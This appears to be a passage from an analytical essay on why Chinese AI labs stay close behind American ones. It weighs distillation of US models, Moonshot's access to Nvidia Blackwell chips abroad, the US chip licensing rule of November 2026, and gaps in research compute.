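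K3's strengths and weaknesses are consistent with some distillation. Mowshowitz judges that it is "somewhat distilled" and closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training. The Decoder suggested that its weakness at hacking also fits. The public versions of American models have safeguards against requests for help with hacking, so a laboratory copying their answers would collect few good examples. But a laboratory with little compute might instead have spent less of it on hacking.

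A weaker sign of copying is that GLM-5, a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu put little weight on this, because the web is full of text that Claude wrote and Z.ai may have picked it up there. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, for example, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune. Moonshot offers that model openly, however, while Kratsios's complaint is about covert copying.

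If distillation explains much of the small lag, American companies can lengthen it by blocking the accounts involved. Chinese developers would also struggle to take the lead, because distillation works best when somebody else has already built a better model. But as long as it works, every advance that an American company sells to the public helps its Chinese competitors. Developers who can draw on American models are also less affected by restrictions on chips, according to a November Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

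### Nvidia chips at home and abroad

Chinese laboratories may also have more compute than the figures for Chinese chipmaking suggest. US rules already barred sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, but until November 2026 they generally let data centres outside China buy these chips and rent them to Chinese customers over the internet.

Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot has published little about its training hardware. Its K3 announcement mentions tests on Nvidia's H20 and on a chip from an "alternative vendor". Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3* took these tests as a sign of how China works around American limits, but testing a model on an H20 doesn't show which chips trained it.

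*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises financing documents that Bloomberg found in November. According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The servers' owner, Lingmeixin, describes itself as a drone distributor. It had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it had no business relationship with Lingmeixin and had neither joined nor approved the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

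Even if the documents are accurate, this deal does not explain K3, because Moonshot had released the model a month earlier. The 256 B300s in the 32 servers are also far too few. At 30% utilisation, they would need more than a year and a half to supply the lower estimate of K3's training compute. The price, however, suggests that Chinese chips cannot do the same job, since Bloomberg estimated that it was about 4.5 times the American rate.

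Smuggling as a whole could add substantially to China's supply of compute. SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into the country. If that meant 200,000 chips as fast as the B300, they would equal about half a million H200s, or more than half of Huawei's output for 2026. If China's best laboratories also train largely on Blackwell-class chips abroad, as Asia Society reported, then the Chinese laboratories closest to the frontier are the ones with the best access to Nvidia chips, which would partly explain how they got so close despite China's smaller supply of compute.

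### The rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, the US government has required licences for advanced AI chips in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. American AI companies were restricting distillation at about the same time, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Both measures test how much Chinese laboratories can do with their own methods and hardware.

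Moonshot responded in the week Washington announced the rule by dropping a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, two people told The Information (*China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). In July, the company had been looking for more Blackwells to train its next model, K4, which it planned to make much larger than K3, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

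Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take 12 months or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report of 26 November, published by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The sources also said that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, was late.

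A longer interval would increase the lag even if each new model were as good as before. Suppose Moonshot is four months behind on the day of a release. Its lag then grows by a month every month until the next one:

| Interval between releases | Lag on release day | Lag just before the next release | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 16 months | 10 months |

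China's overall lag would grow by less than Moonshot's, because other Chinese laboratories release models between Moonshot's releases. But if all of them had to slow down, China's lag could grow by about as much.

These reports support the doubters. If a laboratory owed its position mainly to clever methods, losing its foreign chips would do it little harm. Moonshot apparently expects to need twice as long, which suggests that it relied heavily on those chips and that no Chinese supplier, including Huawei, can replace them quickly. LongCat 2.0 shows that a Chinese company can train a very large model without Nvidia, but it is well short of the frontier.

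The evidence is still limited. Reuters published its report one week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot's forecast of 12 months applies to a complete cutoff, which may never come because Washington could grant licences and data centres could find ways around the rule. The sources are unnamed and may have their own motives. Moonshot has a reason to sound desperate if it wants Beijing to release the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, but it may also want to sound confident because it plans to list its shares in Hong Kong early in 2027.

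The delay at Z.ai is even harder to interpret. Training a large model takes months, so a rule that had been in force for a week can hardly be the main cause, although suppliers may have become cautious before it took effect. Z.ai could also have lost access to American models or run into ordinary technical trouble. Washington tightened access to chips in the same season that American laboratories tightened access to their models, so even a clear slowdown in 2027 would not show which mattered more. It would help to compare laboratories that rented many chips abroad with those that already trained on Chinese chips. If only the first group fell behind, reduced access to rented chips would be the more likely explanation.

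### Experiments, users and AI-assisted research

The final training run takes only a small part of a laboratory's compute. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the cost of the final runs behind their released models:

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
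| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments, unreleased models and generating training data. OpenAI had at least 24 times as much to spend on it as either Chinese company.

A laboratory behind the frontier may need fewer experiments, because it can read papers, study how the leading models behave, or simply learn that something is possible and concentrate on that. Denain and Wu reasoned that such followers should then spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax does, but its share falls to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, so the evidence for this advantage is weak. If it exists, it helps explain how China can stay only a few months behind with so little compute. It would shrink as Chinese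 laboratories approached the frontier, because they would have fewer results to copy and would have to run more failed experiments of their own.

Serving users takes compute too. Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that within four days of releasing K3, Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the chips to serve them. A company in that position loses revenue that could have paid for its next model. Since K3's parameters are public, companies with more chips can serve the model, which spreads Chinese AI abroad but does not necessarily earn Moonshot anything.

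By McGuire's figures, American cloud companies spend seven times as much on data centres as their Chinese counterparts, which suggests that this shortage will last. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion (Caixin Global, 2026), although that covers much more than data centres. The gap in computing power is probably wider than the gap in spending, because Chinese buyers pay much more for restricted Nvidia chips and get less computing power per dollar from Huawei's.

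Compute may soon matter more for research. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the Moonshot team's work on optimising kernels. In Moonshot's tests of kernel optimisation, each model worked on its own for up to 24 hours, writing and timing new code. This help could make it easier to switch to Ascend chips, but it uses chips that could be serving customers or training the next model. A laboratory with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI agents on research. If these agents come to do most of the work, American laboratories could also pull ahead in the research ideas that have so far kept Chinese models close.
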